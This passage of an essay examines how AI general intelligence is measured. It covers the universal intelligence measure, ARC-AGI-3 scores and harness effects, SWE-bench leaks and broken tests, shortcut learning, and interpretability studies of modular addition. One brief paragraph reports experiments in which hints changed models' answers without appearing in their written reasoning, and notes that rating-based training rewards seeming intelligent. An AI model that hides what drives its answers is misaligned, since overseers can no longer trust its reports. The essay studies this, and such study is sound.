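Nobody can compute the score exactly, because each environment's weight depends on the length of the shortest program that describes it, and no general method can find that length. An examiner with a 500-bit program that describes a maze would have to run every shorter program to see whether any of them describes the same maze. Some would still be running after a year, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine which programs will ever stop. If she finds a shorter description she can revise the weight upwards, but she can never be sure that she has found the shortest. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore call the measure "only asymptotically computable" and say that it is not straightforward to build a practical test from it. An examiner can approximate the measure by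 drawing programs at random, with short ones more likely to come up, and letting the agent spend a limited time in each. The result then depends on the programming language, because an environment that takes ten more bits to describe in one language than in another gets about a thousandth of the weight.

The weighting is also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter justify it by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their emphasis on making good decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. The weighting has odd consequences, since an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe counts for 2⁻⁹⁹⁰ as much as one that takes 10. A complex task such as running a hospital would therefore contribute practically nothing to an agent's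 score. A defender could reply that an agent that does well in many simple environments must be good at learning, and would probably learn to run the hospital too. That may be true, but the score does not test it.

No language model has an exact universal-intelligence score, and researchers now use the formula mainly to define progress in AI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, describes progress as an increase in an agent's "hypothetical" score.

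### Learning something new

Legg and Hutter score an agent on what it achieves, regardless of what it knew beforehand. The computer scientist François Chollet thinks this is the wrong thing to measure. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks require it to generalise. Skill is only the product of this process. With enough built-in knowledge or practice, engineers can make a system very skilled at almost any task while leaving it hardly able to cope with a new one.

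Chollet's definition conflicts with the Nature article's conclusion about two chess masters, one who learned slowly and one who learned quickly. Chollet could agree that the two play equally well and still call the faster learner more intelligent, other things being equal. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, takes a sensible middle position. It treats efficient learning as a manifestation of intelligence but questions whether our broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it.

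An examiner can't obtain Chollet's measure from outputs alone. Suppose two pupils both get 80 per cent in a Dutch exam after a year of lessons, but one of them already spoke German. Their exam papers don't show which of them is the better learner. The examiner can observe how quickly each pupil picks up a new rule during a lesson, which is behaviour, but she also needs to know what each knew before the first lesson. She could learn that from their backgrounds, without examining their brains. For an AI system, the equivalent information is mostly about its training data, which developers seldom disclose.

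Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, try to avoid this problem by designing puzzles that prior knowledge should not help solve. In ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The winning program in a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles by trying combinations of handwritten operations. OpenAI's o3 later scored 87.5 per cent on another set that ARC Prize kept from the public. In response, *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence: OpenAI's o3 Is Not AGI* (2025) questioned whether the puzzles were a suitable measure of intelligence.

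The current version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small video games without instructions, so the player has to work out what the keys do and how to win. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to sixteen colours and can use at most five keys, an undo button and clicks on cells. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, and require only basic knowledge, such as that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. The designers also check that the games are not too similar. They probably count two games as too alike if a single program that solves both is no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined, for example 200 lines or fewer when the separate solutions take 200 lines each.

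The score depends on how many moves a player makes, but not on how long it thinks. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the rule at launch:

score for a level = (human moves ÷ AI moves)², up to a maximum of 1

The human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that person needed 10 moves to complete a level, a system that needs 20 scores 25 per cent for that level, and one that needs 100 scores 1 per cent. A very low score can therefore mean that a system doesn't win, or that it wins but uses many more moves than the person did.

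| Date (2026) | Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC Prize's standard | 0.50 per cent |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's standard | 7.8 per cent |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | ARC Prize's standard | 30.2 per cent |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own | 38.3 per cent |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's standard | 62.7 per cent |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9 per cent |

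The March figure comes from a revision in April. At launch, the best reported score was 0.37 per cent, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that, on 96 per cent of levels, Astra with the Provider Adapter used fewer moves than the median person who completed the level. The median is easier to beat than the second-best of ten people, but the result still surprised the foundation, which had expected people to keep needing fewer moves than machines.

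Counting moves measures how much experience of a game a system needs, but not how much relevant experience it had before the game began. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a Gemini model working on the earlier puzzles referred to colours by their correct code numbers, although its instructions did not include the code, so it had presumably met the puzzles in training. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises a similar doubt about ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format had become public, and the model improved on its predecessor much less on another designer's private set of puzzle games than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse when one of those private games combined rules in a less familiar way. Training on similar games would explain this pattern, although nobody outside Anthropic knows whether it happened. The same doubt applies to Astra, which OpenAI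 released half a year after the format became public.

### Which system got the score?

A language model needs software, called a harness, to play a game. The harness shows the model each screen, passes on its move and controls what earlier information the model can still see on the next turn. Under ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter instead uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's internal reasoning between turns, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and condenses older material when the record gets too long.

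The difference is like that between two chess players, one of whom forgets everything after each move except what is on a notepad. TNW points out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even when its reasoning setting was "none", 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness at the maximum setting. TNW also admits that its first report compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness. Astra's comparable score in that harness is 62.7 per cent.

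OpenAI had complained about the standard set-up in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 38.3 per cent came from keeping its reasoning and condensing its record. That is nearly five times 7.8 per cent, rather than triple, as in the title, so the two figures may come from different sets of games. Chollet replied, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that general settings available to every customer are acceptable, but that harnesses made for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, are not.

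His distinction seems right. In an experiment with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used a handmade harness and scored 97.1 per cent on a game that the harness was designed for, but 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. Much of the skill evidently came from whoever wrote the harness. Preserved reasoning, by contrast, contains nothing about the game that the model didn't work out for itself. People also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so in this respect the adapter may be closer to the conditions under which people played.

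The tested system is therefore the model together with its harness, so "Astra scored 99.9 per cent" is incomplete without naming the harness. A functionalist has a further reason to count the harness as part of the system. What the drinks machine does after receiving a coin depends on its state, and a harness that preserves or discards a model's reasoning changes which states the whole system can be in. To credit the model alone, an examiner would have to establish that the harness supplied no knowledge of the games, which she could do by reading the harness's code or trying new games, without examining the model's weights. This matters for claims such as that of the software project Strands Agents, which reports 99.95 per cent for Claude Opus 5 with the project's own harness, compared with an official score of 30.16 per cent.

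ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. But it said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and in September it repeated that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world situations. EconoTimes (2026) noted on 28 October that Astra's two results do not establish whether the model meets OpenAI's definition of AGI, which concerns economically valuable work. By the end of October, OpenAI had published no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of such work.

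### What a pass would mean

| Test | What a pass would support | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Three-player Turing test | In a short chat, most people can't tell the system from a person | Whether it can solve hard or unfamiliar problems |
| Levels of AGI, "competent" | It does most tasks on some list as well as the median skilled adult | Whether the list is fair, and whether it can learn other tasks |
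| Ten-ability battery, 100 per cent | It matches a well-educated adult on each kind of task | Whether the tasks draw on the same abilities in a machine as in people |
| High estimated universal intelligence | It earns rewards in many simple environments | Whether it can cope with complicated ones |
| ARC-AGI-3, 100 per cent | It works out small, unfamiliar games in about as few moves as a capable beginner | How much training that took, and whether it can handle open-ended problems |

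Passing one of these tests is weak evidence that a system would pass the others. GPT-4.5 passed for a person in early 2025, and a year later much newer models were still scoring below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. General intelligence requires both breadth and the ability to handle unfamiliar tasks, so the most informative result would be high scores on both the ten-ability battery and ARC-AGI-3 by the same model in the same harness. Hendrycks and colleagues have not published a score for Astra on the battery. Whether it would still get zero for long-term memory storage may depend on whether the graders allow it a harness that keeps its notes.

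## When does a high score show a general ability rather than a shortcut?

High scores on several tests support a claim of general intelligence only if each test measures the ability in its name. Psychologists call the degree to which a test does so its construct validity. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl developed the idea in 1955, arguing that psychologists must define an ability independently of any one test and then find out whether the test measures it. They were replying to people who defined an ability by the test for it, such as Edwin Boring, who declared in 1923 that intelligence is what the tests test. By that definition, no intelligence test could measure the wrong thing. Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, argues that AI researchers have returned to Boring's approach by labelling a set of questions a reasoning benchmark and then treating a high score on it as evidence of reasoning.

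The multiplication exam has good construct validity as long as candidates can get the answers only by multiplying. Suppose the exam is multiple-choice, and only one of the four options for 4,729 × 6,183 ends in 7. A candidate who works out that 9 × 3 is 27 can pick 29,239,407 without doing the rest. Another candidate may have memorised the answers from a leaked copy of the paper. That is a real skill, but it doesn't extend beyond the range the exam covers. In tests of AI, researchers have found cues that give answers away, leaked questions and similarly narrow skills.

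### Questions from the training data

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. The model receives a description of a bug and the project's code from before the bug was fixed, and has to write a fix without seeing the automatic tests that check it. OpenAI published the set in 2024, after engineers had removed faulty problems, and it became a standard measure of programming ability. But the projects are public, and developers train their models on public code.

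*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI looked for leaks. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the problems with their official solutions and had it question three other models for up to fifteen turns to see how much they could recite. Another model checked the worst cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given the details away. Given one problem's ID number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the problem's text and the official repair, including the exact line numbers. Every model OpenAI tested could recite such details for some problems.

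GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's chain of thought mentioned that the software's developers might have added such a parameter around version 4.1. The 31 problems make up 6.2 per cent of the set, while the best score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much leaks raised any score, so nobody can simply subtract their effect. The company stopped reporting results on the set, and the research group Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI got all of its evidence from what the models wrote and from knowing where the problems came from, without needing to examine the weights.

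### Cues that give the answer away

The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a network from 2018 that was very good at telling malignant from benign skin lesions in photographs. The network was more likely to label a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. Doctors' photographs of malignant lesions often included one, and the people who trained the network did not notice this at first.

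A more recent dispute concerns Centaur, a language model that Marcel Binz and his colleagues trained further on the results of psychological experiments to predict what people do in them. It does well across 160 experiments, according to the preprint of Liu and Ding's *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025). The model might understand the tasks, or it might exploit statistical regularities in the text of the experiments. Liu and Ding tested this by changing the instructions. Someone who understands a task will answer differently when told to do something different, but Centaur kept choosing the answers that fitted the original instructions. Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues ran other tests and found that the model's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from those of people, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model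 of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

A model can also get full marks using only part of the information that the ability requires. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on lists of moves from 20 million games of Othello, including a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The transformer's preferred next move was legal 99.9 per cent of the time. That score doesn't show that it kept track of the whole board, because two different boards can allow exactly the same moves, and naming a legal move doesn't require telling them apart.

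The researchers therefore taught copies of the network 100 small new tasks, labelling every board 0 or 1 at random for each task. A network that uses the board should treat two different boards differently in many of these tasks. On a scale where 0 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect discrimination, the transformer scored 0.63 for pairs of boards with different legal moves and only 0.46 for pairs with the same legal moves. It seems to have grouped boards partly by which moves were legal next. Training on the games still helped it learn to say which colour had more pieces on the board. It got 95.6 per cent right, against 75.4 per cent for the same kind of network without that training.

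### Knowing the definition

A short exam can test a person's grasp of a concept because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of questions a "keystone" if nobody who misunderstands the concept would answer all of them correctly. But a keystone rules out only human misunderstandings. If a model misunderstands the concept in a way that no person would, it can answer every keystone question correctly and still go wrong elsewhere.

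The paper measured how often this happens by asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models got 94.2 per cent of the definitions right. When they had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40 per cent of the time at producing an example, and 40 per cent of the time at changing a text so that it did or didn't fit the concept. They also misjudged whether a given example fitted the concept about 27 per cent of the time, which the paper reports as 55 per cent because it uses a scale where 100 means guessing. In one case GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

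The weak point is the assumption that people who can define a concept can also apply it. Plenty of students can recite the definition of a Shakespearean sonnet and still write a bad one, so we can't judge how strange the models' failures are without knowing how often people with the right definition fail at the same tasks. Some of the labels are also debatable, because experts had to judge whether posts from a Reddit forum showed a particular bias. The seven models are from 2024 and early 2025, so their failure rates may not apply to current ones. Whatever the rates are, a question that is good enough to certify a person may not be good enough to certify a machine, because the examiner chose it with human mistakes in mind.

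### Planets without gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could accurately predict the positions of planets from the shape of their orbits, but his method was of no use for other problems. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained the orbits and a great deal else. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that learns to predict orbits learns a method that works only for orbits, like Kepler's, or a more general law, like Newton's.

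Researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, each given as a list of positions for up to ten planets. For systems it had never seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planets stayed still. So the network did extremely well on new systems of the kind it had trained on, with no leaked answers to rely on.

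The researchers then tested what it would do with a new kind of task. A physicist who learns the force on a planet at a few points of its orbit can fill in the rest with Newton's law:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between the planet and its sun, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, and r is the distance between them. The researchers trained the network further on the forces in our own solar system, giving it the right answer for 1 per cent of the positions, and it predicted the rest badly. They repeated the exercise with the size of the force in 10,000 simulated systems, then used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the network's predictions. From five samples of those predictions, it found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)). Like two of the others, it doesn't contain r, so the force would be the same however far the planet was from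 its sun.

In a broader test, they trained copies of the network on 100 artificial quantities calculated from the planets' positions, velocities and masses. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in very similar states.

Even these few examples contained enough information to recover Newton's law. When the researchers gave a simple statistical method the same examples along with the true positions, velocities and masses, it recovered the law from all five samples. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the network had to infer those facts from the orbits, and an orbit doesn't always reveal a planet's mass. A light planet and a heavy one follow the same path round a much heavier sun. But the researchers had allowed for this by including two of the correct forces from each test system in the training examples, so that only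 the distance still varied. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses. Its predictions fitted a formula in which the force falls exponentially with distance, which is also wrong.

Critics of behavioural tests have cases like this in mind, in which a system gives excellent answers without the understanding we would expect behind them. Yet Vafa and colleagues found this one with a behavioural test. They had to be able to train the network further, but they drew their conclusions from its answers. They preferred this method to inspecting the network's internals because internals are hard to interpret, and because finding information inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it.

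Their result doesn't show that such networks can't learn Newton's law. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of the failure to the way the network received its data. Each coordinate became one of 7,000 labels, and the network had to learn from scratch which labels stood for neighbouring places. After fixing this, they found signs in the activations that networks shown a long stretch of an orbit fit an ellipse to it, as Kepler did, while networks shown only the last two positions compute forces. The networks that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions, so ranking the networks by how well they predicted orbits would have put the ones that computed forces at the bottom.

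### Is AI research repeating behaviourism?

In 1913 John B. Watson argued that psychologists should study only observable behaviour. Many followed him until the late 1950s, when the cognitive revolution made it respectable again to explain behaviour by internal processes. Konigsberg thinks AI researchers are still waiting for a similar revolution. He says they inherited from Turing the rule that behaviour is sufficient evidence of intelligence. Like Marcus and his co-authors, he objects that different processes can lead to the same answer, and he concludes that better benchmarks of the same sort won't let us determine which process produced it.

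He doesn't think asking a model for its chain of thought helps, because that is one more output. He cites experiments in which a hint about the right answer changed models' answers but did not appear in their written reasoning. He also points out that developers train models to produce answers that people rate highly, and people like answers that seem intelligent. Such training makes an intelligent manner weaker evidence of intelligence. He wants researchers who claim that a system reasons or understands to support the claim with several kinds of evidence, including evidence from its internals.

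His history also includes a good test of his argument. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of objects made of blocks, and asked whether the two objects were the same but turned to different angles, or mirror images of each other. Each extra 60 degrees between the objects added about one second to the time people took to answer. If people had been comparing lists of features, the angle should have made no difference. Shepard and Metzler inferred that people turn one object in their minds, at a steady speed, until it matches the other.

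Psychologists discovered this from behaviour alone. Jean Berko also relied on behaviour in another of Konigsberg's examples, from 1958. She showed children a drawing of an imaginary creature called a wug, then a drawing of two, and the children said "wugs". They could not have heard the word before, so they must have been applying a rule. These psychologists could infer internal processes from behaviour because they had designed their experiments so that different processes would lead to different behaviour.

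Konigsberg includes response times, patterns of error and tests of transfer among the evidence he wants, but he counts such tests as a departure from behavioural evaluation. In one of his examples, a 2023 study, researchers inserted an irrelevant sentence into simple mathematics problems, and models' scores dropped by more than 20 percentage points in some conditions. The Yale Review gives a similar problem, about a man who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, because the size of the kiwis doesn't matter. Researchers in such studies change the questions and read the answers, which is plainly a behavioural test. Konigsberg's argument is therefore strong against people who only count right answers, but much weaker against behavioural evidence in general.

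He could fairly reply that behaviour only narrows the possibilities. After Shepard and Metzler's result, Stephen Kosslyn and Zenon Pylyshyn went on to defend quite different accounts of mental images, and in 1978 John Anderson argued that some rival models of this kind predict exactly the same behaviour. How much this matters depends on the question. Finding out how the mind stores an image may require evidence from the brain, but finding out whether people can recognise an object at any angle, including angles they have never seen it at, does not require knowing how the image is stored.

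### When the test is at fault

A low score can mislead as well. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, what someone can do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A pupil who can multiply may fail an exam because it is in a language she can't read. The psychologist Chaz Firestone has argued that comparisons between humans and machines need the same distinction, because a machine may fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, the harness has a large effect on scores in ARC-AGI-3.

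SWE-bench Verified had this fault as well as the leaks. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers checked each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). Some hidden tests accepted only one solution. One set of tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the description, so many correct repairs failed. Other tests required work that was not in the description, such as repairing three faults when it covered only one. If none of the 82 problems could be solved without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84 per cent on the whole set, only slightly more than the best models did. The set therefore made some models look better than they were and also hid what they could do.

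OpenAI recommended another set, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI then audited that set too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. If 30 per cent are broken, a model that fails fewer than 20 per cent of the tasks must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these passes may be legitimate, since a model can guess what an unclear description means. But the human reviewers judged that the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the tasks was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass.

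It is often harder to tell whether a failure lies in the system or in the test. Vafa and colleagues also gave a small version of their force problem to three large language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). For each of five solar systems, the models received a planet's position at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to supply the missing force values. Most of the results were poor. Newton's law surely appeared many times in the models' training text, but the prompt labelled the numbers "outcomes" without identifying them as forces. The models may have failed to recognise the quantity, or to carry out hundreds of calculations in one reply. Researchers could test these explanations by telling the models what the numbers were, or by asking for a single value.

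### What a convincing test needs

Each of these problems suggests a change to the test. The examiner aims to make a pass unlikely for a system that lacks the ability, without making the test harder for one that has it. By Bayes' rule, a pass is then much stronger evidence of the ability.

| Change to the multiplication exam | Someone who can multiply | Someone with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs of numbers, chosen after the candidates have finished studying | Scores as before | Fails, if she learned the answers from a leaked paper |
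| A story about 4,729 crates of 6,183 nails, some of them rusty | Gives the same answer | May go wrong, if she relied on familiar wording |
| Four options that all end in 7 | Scores as before | Gets about a quarter right, if she looked only at the last digit |
| Five-digit numbers | Takes longer and makes a few more slips | Has no answer, if she learned a table of four-digit products |

New test items protect against leaks if they really are new, which their dates can often confirm. The Yale Review reports that GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. But new items aren't enough, because a model can still use a shortcut on them, as Vafa's network did when it predicted orbits in new solar systems almost perfectly. The examiner also has to vary the form of the questions and the kind of task, and should decide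 in advance which variations someone with the ability ought to manage. If irrelevant details in a problem also make people do worse, a slight drop in a model's score doesn't show that it lacks their ability.

The most informative of these changes are those for which different processes lead to different mistakes. Konigsberg proposes comparing problems that have a familiar structure but new content with problems that have familiar content but a new structure. He expects a system that reasons to do better on the first kind, and one that relies on memory to do better on the second. The second prediction looks doubtful, because a system that remembers a famous puzzle will probably give the original answer to a version with the same characters but different rules. That mistake still suggests reliance on memory, since a person who misunderstood the new rules could go wrong in many ways and would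 have no particular reason to arrive at the old answer. Centaur made this sort of mistake when Liu and Ding changed its instructions.

An examiner can control only for the shortcuts she has thought of. Researchers who work with infants and animals spend years learning to design such controls, but the people who trained the skin-lesion network would have had to suspect that it was using the rulers in the photographs before they could remove them.

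## What does looking inside an AI model add?

An examiner who looks inside a system might find a shortcut that she would never have thought to test for. The philosopher Raphaël Millière, in *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken*, wants inspection to play a larger part. He argues that there are hard limits to what we can learn about intelligence from behaviour, and that anyone who wants to demonstrate intelligence must stop chasing high scores and uncover the mechanisms behind the behaviour. He also invokes Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Like Marcus's complaint about benchmarks, Goodhart's law is a reason to design better tests. Millière's claim about mechanisms goes further, and whether it is right depends on what researchers can find inside a model and what their findings would prove.

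### Reading, changing and tracing

The simplest method, called probing, is to read information out of a network's activations. Suppose researchers want to know whether a network that receives whole numbers keeps track of which ones are even. They record its activations for 1,000 numbers and use 800 of the records to fit a simple formula that predicts "even" or "odd". If the formula is right about nearly all of the other 200, the activations contain the information. The formula has to be simple because a powerful one might compute the answer itself. Even if the activations contain the information, the network may not use it, which is one reason Vafa and colleagues preferred a behavioural method in their work on orbits.

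Researchers can test whether a network uses a piece of information by changing its activations while it runs and seeing how the output changes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the activity they had linked to Texas and, using a similar prompt about Oakland, switched on the activity they had linked to California, the model answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin should not have responded this way. But the researchers also found signs of such a link, so "Austin" came partly from two steps of reasoning, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, and partly from a shortcut.

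The most ambitious method is to trace a circuit, the part of a network that carries out a particular task. This is difficult in a large model because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate parts of the first, using 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, calls the second network a "replacement model". For each prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly the active features affected one another and the answer. They discarded the weak links, grouped features with similar meanings and drew a diagram of the result. The diagram is only a hypothesis about the original model, so they tested it by intervening in that model.

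### Adding on a clock

Researchers can trace circuits much more completely in very small networks. They often study modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock it is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers and kept the rest for testing. The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others, as it would if it had only memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, it began to get nearly all the others right too. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

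Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network places each number on a circle and adds by rotation. On an ordinary clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. A network can't simply add these angles, because it stores each one as two coordinates, a cosine and a sine. But it can multiply the coordinates and combine the products:

cos(300° + 90°) = cos 300° × cos 90° − sin 300° × sin 90° = 0.5 × 0 + 0.87 × 1 = 0.87

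sin(300° + 90°) = sin 300° × cos 90° + cos 300° × sin 90° = −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30 degrees, which is one o'clock. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and this point. One o'clock scores 1, two o'clock scores 0.87 and seven o'clock, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With 113 hours on the circle, the right answer and its neighbour would be only about three degrees apart and would get almost the same score. The network solves this by using several circles, each with different spacing between the numbers. In the main example it used five, with neighbouring numbers about 45, 112, 131, 134 and 166 degrees apart. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and the next number scores about −2.

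To check this explanation, the researchers removed the components of the computation that correspond to the five circles, and the network then did no better than chance. When they instead removed the other 95 per cent of components, it did slightly better than it had with all of them in place.

They also used the explanation to follow the network's progress during training. The circles developed gradually, well before the test score jumped. The score rose only when training began to remove the memorised answers, after the network had learned the general method. Before the score rose, an examiner with only the test results would have concluded that the network had just memorised its answers. She would have been right about what it could do, but she would have missed the method forming inside it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses this case to show that inspection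 can reveal how a network learns as well as what it has learned.

### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that not every network that masters modular addition does it by rotation, so we can't identify the method from the answers alone. They trained networks to add on a clock with 59 hours and compared a standard transformer with one whose attention (the part that sets how much each token affects the others) was fixed. Both reached perfect accuracy. The standard network seemed to use rotation, which Zhong and colleagues called the Clock algorithm, while the other used a method they called the Pizza algorithm.

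In the Pizza algorithm, the network takes the point halfway between the two numbers instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock, the point halfway between 10 and 3 lies at 15 degrees, and the point halfway between 6 and 7 lies at 195 degrees, exactly opposite. All pairs that add up to one o'clock have their halfway points on this line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line. The network therefore only has to identify the line, as if it were finding a slice of pizza. But a halfway point near the centre is close to all the lines at once, so the method gives a weaker result:

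score for answer c = |cos(15° × (a − b))| × cos(30° × (a + b − c))

| Sum on a twelve-hour clock | Right answer | Its score by the Clock algorithm | Its score by the Pizza algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 7 + 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

Seven and one are opposite, so their halfway point is the centre and every answer scores zero. A network can still get the sum right by using additional circles on which the two numbers are not opposite. When Zhong and colleagues restricted their Pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and it failed completely when the two numbers were certain distances apart. They had predicted this weakness from their account of the mechanism, although the intact network never made a mistake.

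Someone who saw only the final answers could not have told the two networks apart. But the researchers' main evidence for the Pizza algorithm was that the right answer's score depended on the distance between the two numbers. The scores are part of the output, so an examiner who can see the score for each answer could find the same pattern without looking inside the network.

There may also be many more than two methods of adding. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained placed the numbers on circles, and only 6 to 12 per cent of the deeper ones did. The researchers did not work out how the rest added.

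More recently, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, disputed that Clock and Pizza are different. They downloaded the two original networks and studied whole groups of neurons together. In both networks, the inputs to these groups formed the same flat disc, which is what the Pizza algorithm produces. They conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not occur naturally. However, they did find a different arrangement in networks that receive the two numbers side by side instead of adding their coordinates at the start.

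Even real differences may disappear in a more abstract description. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe all these networks as using an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one split a sum into smaller ones. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and when divided by 4. The only number from 0 to 11 with both remainders is 1, so that is the answer. A 59-hour clock can't be divided this way, because 59 is prime. Instead, each group of neurons picks out a range of candidate answers, and the ranges overlap only at the right one. McCracken and colleagues compare the different networks to programs that carry out the same search but store their data differently.

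Marr's level of procedure therefore contains several levels. Two networks can follow the same procedure in outline but differ in the details, so someone who says that intelligence depends on mechanism has to specify how much detail matters.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the difference is easier to see. Each network in the example draws one picture by taking the position of a point and returning the colour there, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor chose one or more of fifteen images, and the program slightly varied the networks that drew them to produce the next fifteen. Kumar and colleagues then built a second network with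 the same layout but random weights, and trained it in the usual way to reproduce the skull. The two pictures look identical.

The researchers could also display the activity of each neuron as a picture. In the bred network, a symmetrical pattern appears early, and later neurons add features such as the eyes and mouth to both sides at once. In the trained network, the pictures are disorderly patchworks, and the two halves match only in the last layer. Changing a single weight in the bred network may open the mouth or close one eye, but in the trained network it distorts the skull meaninglessly.

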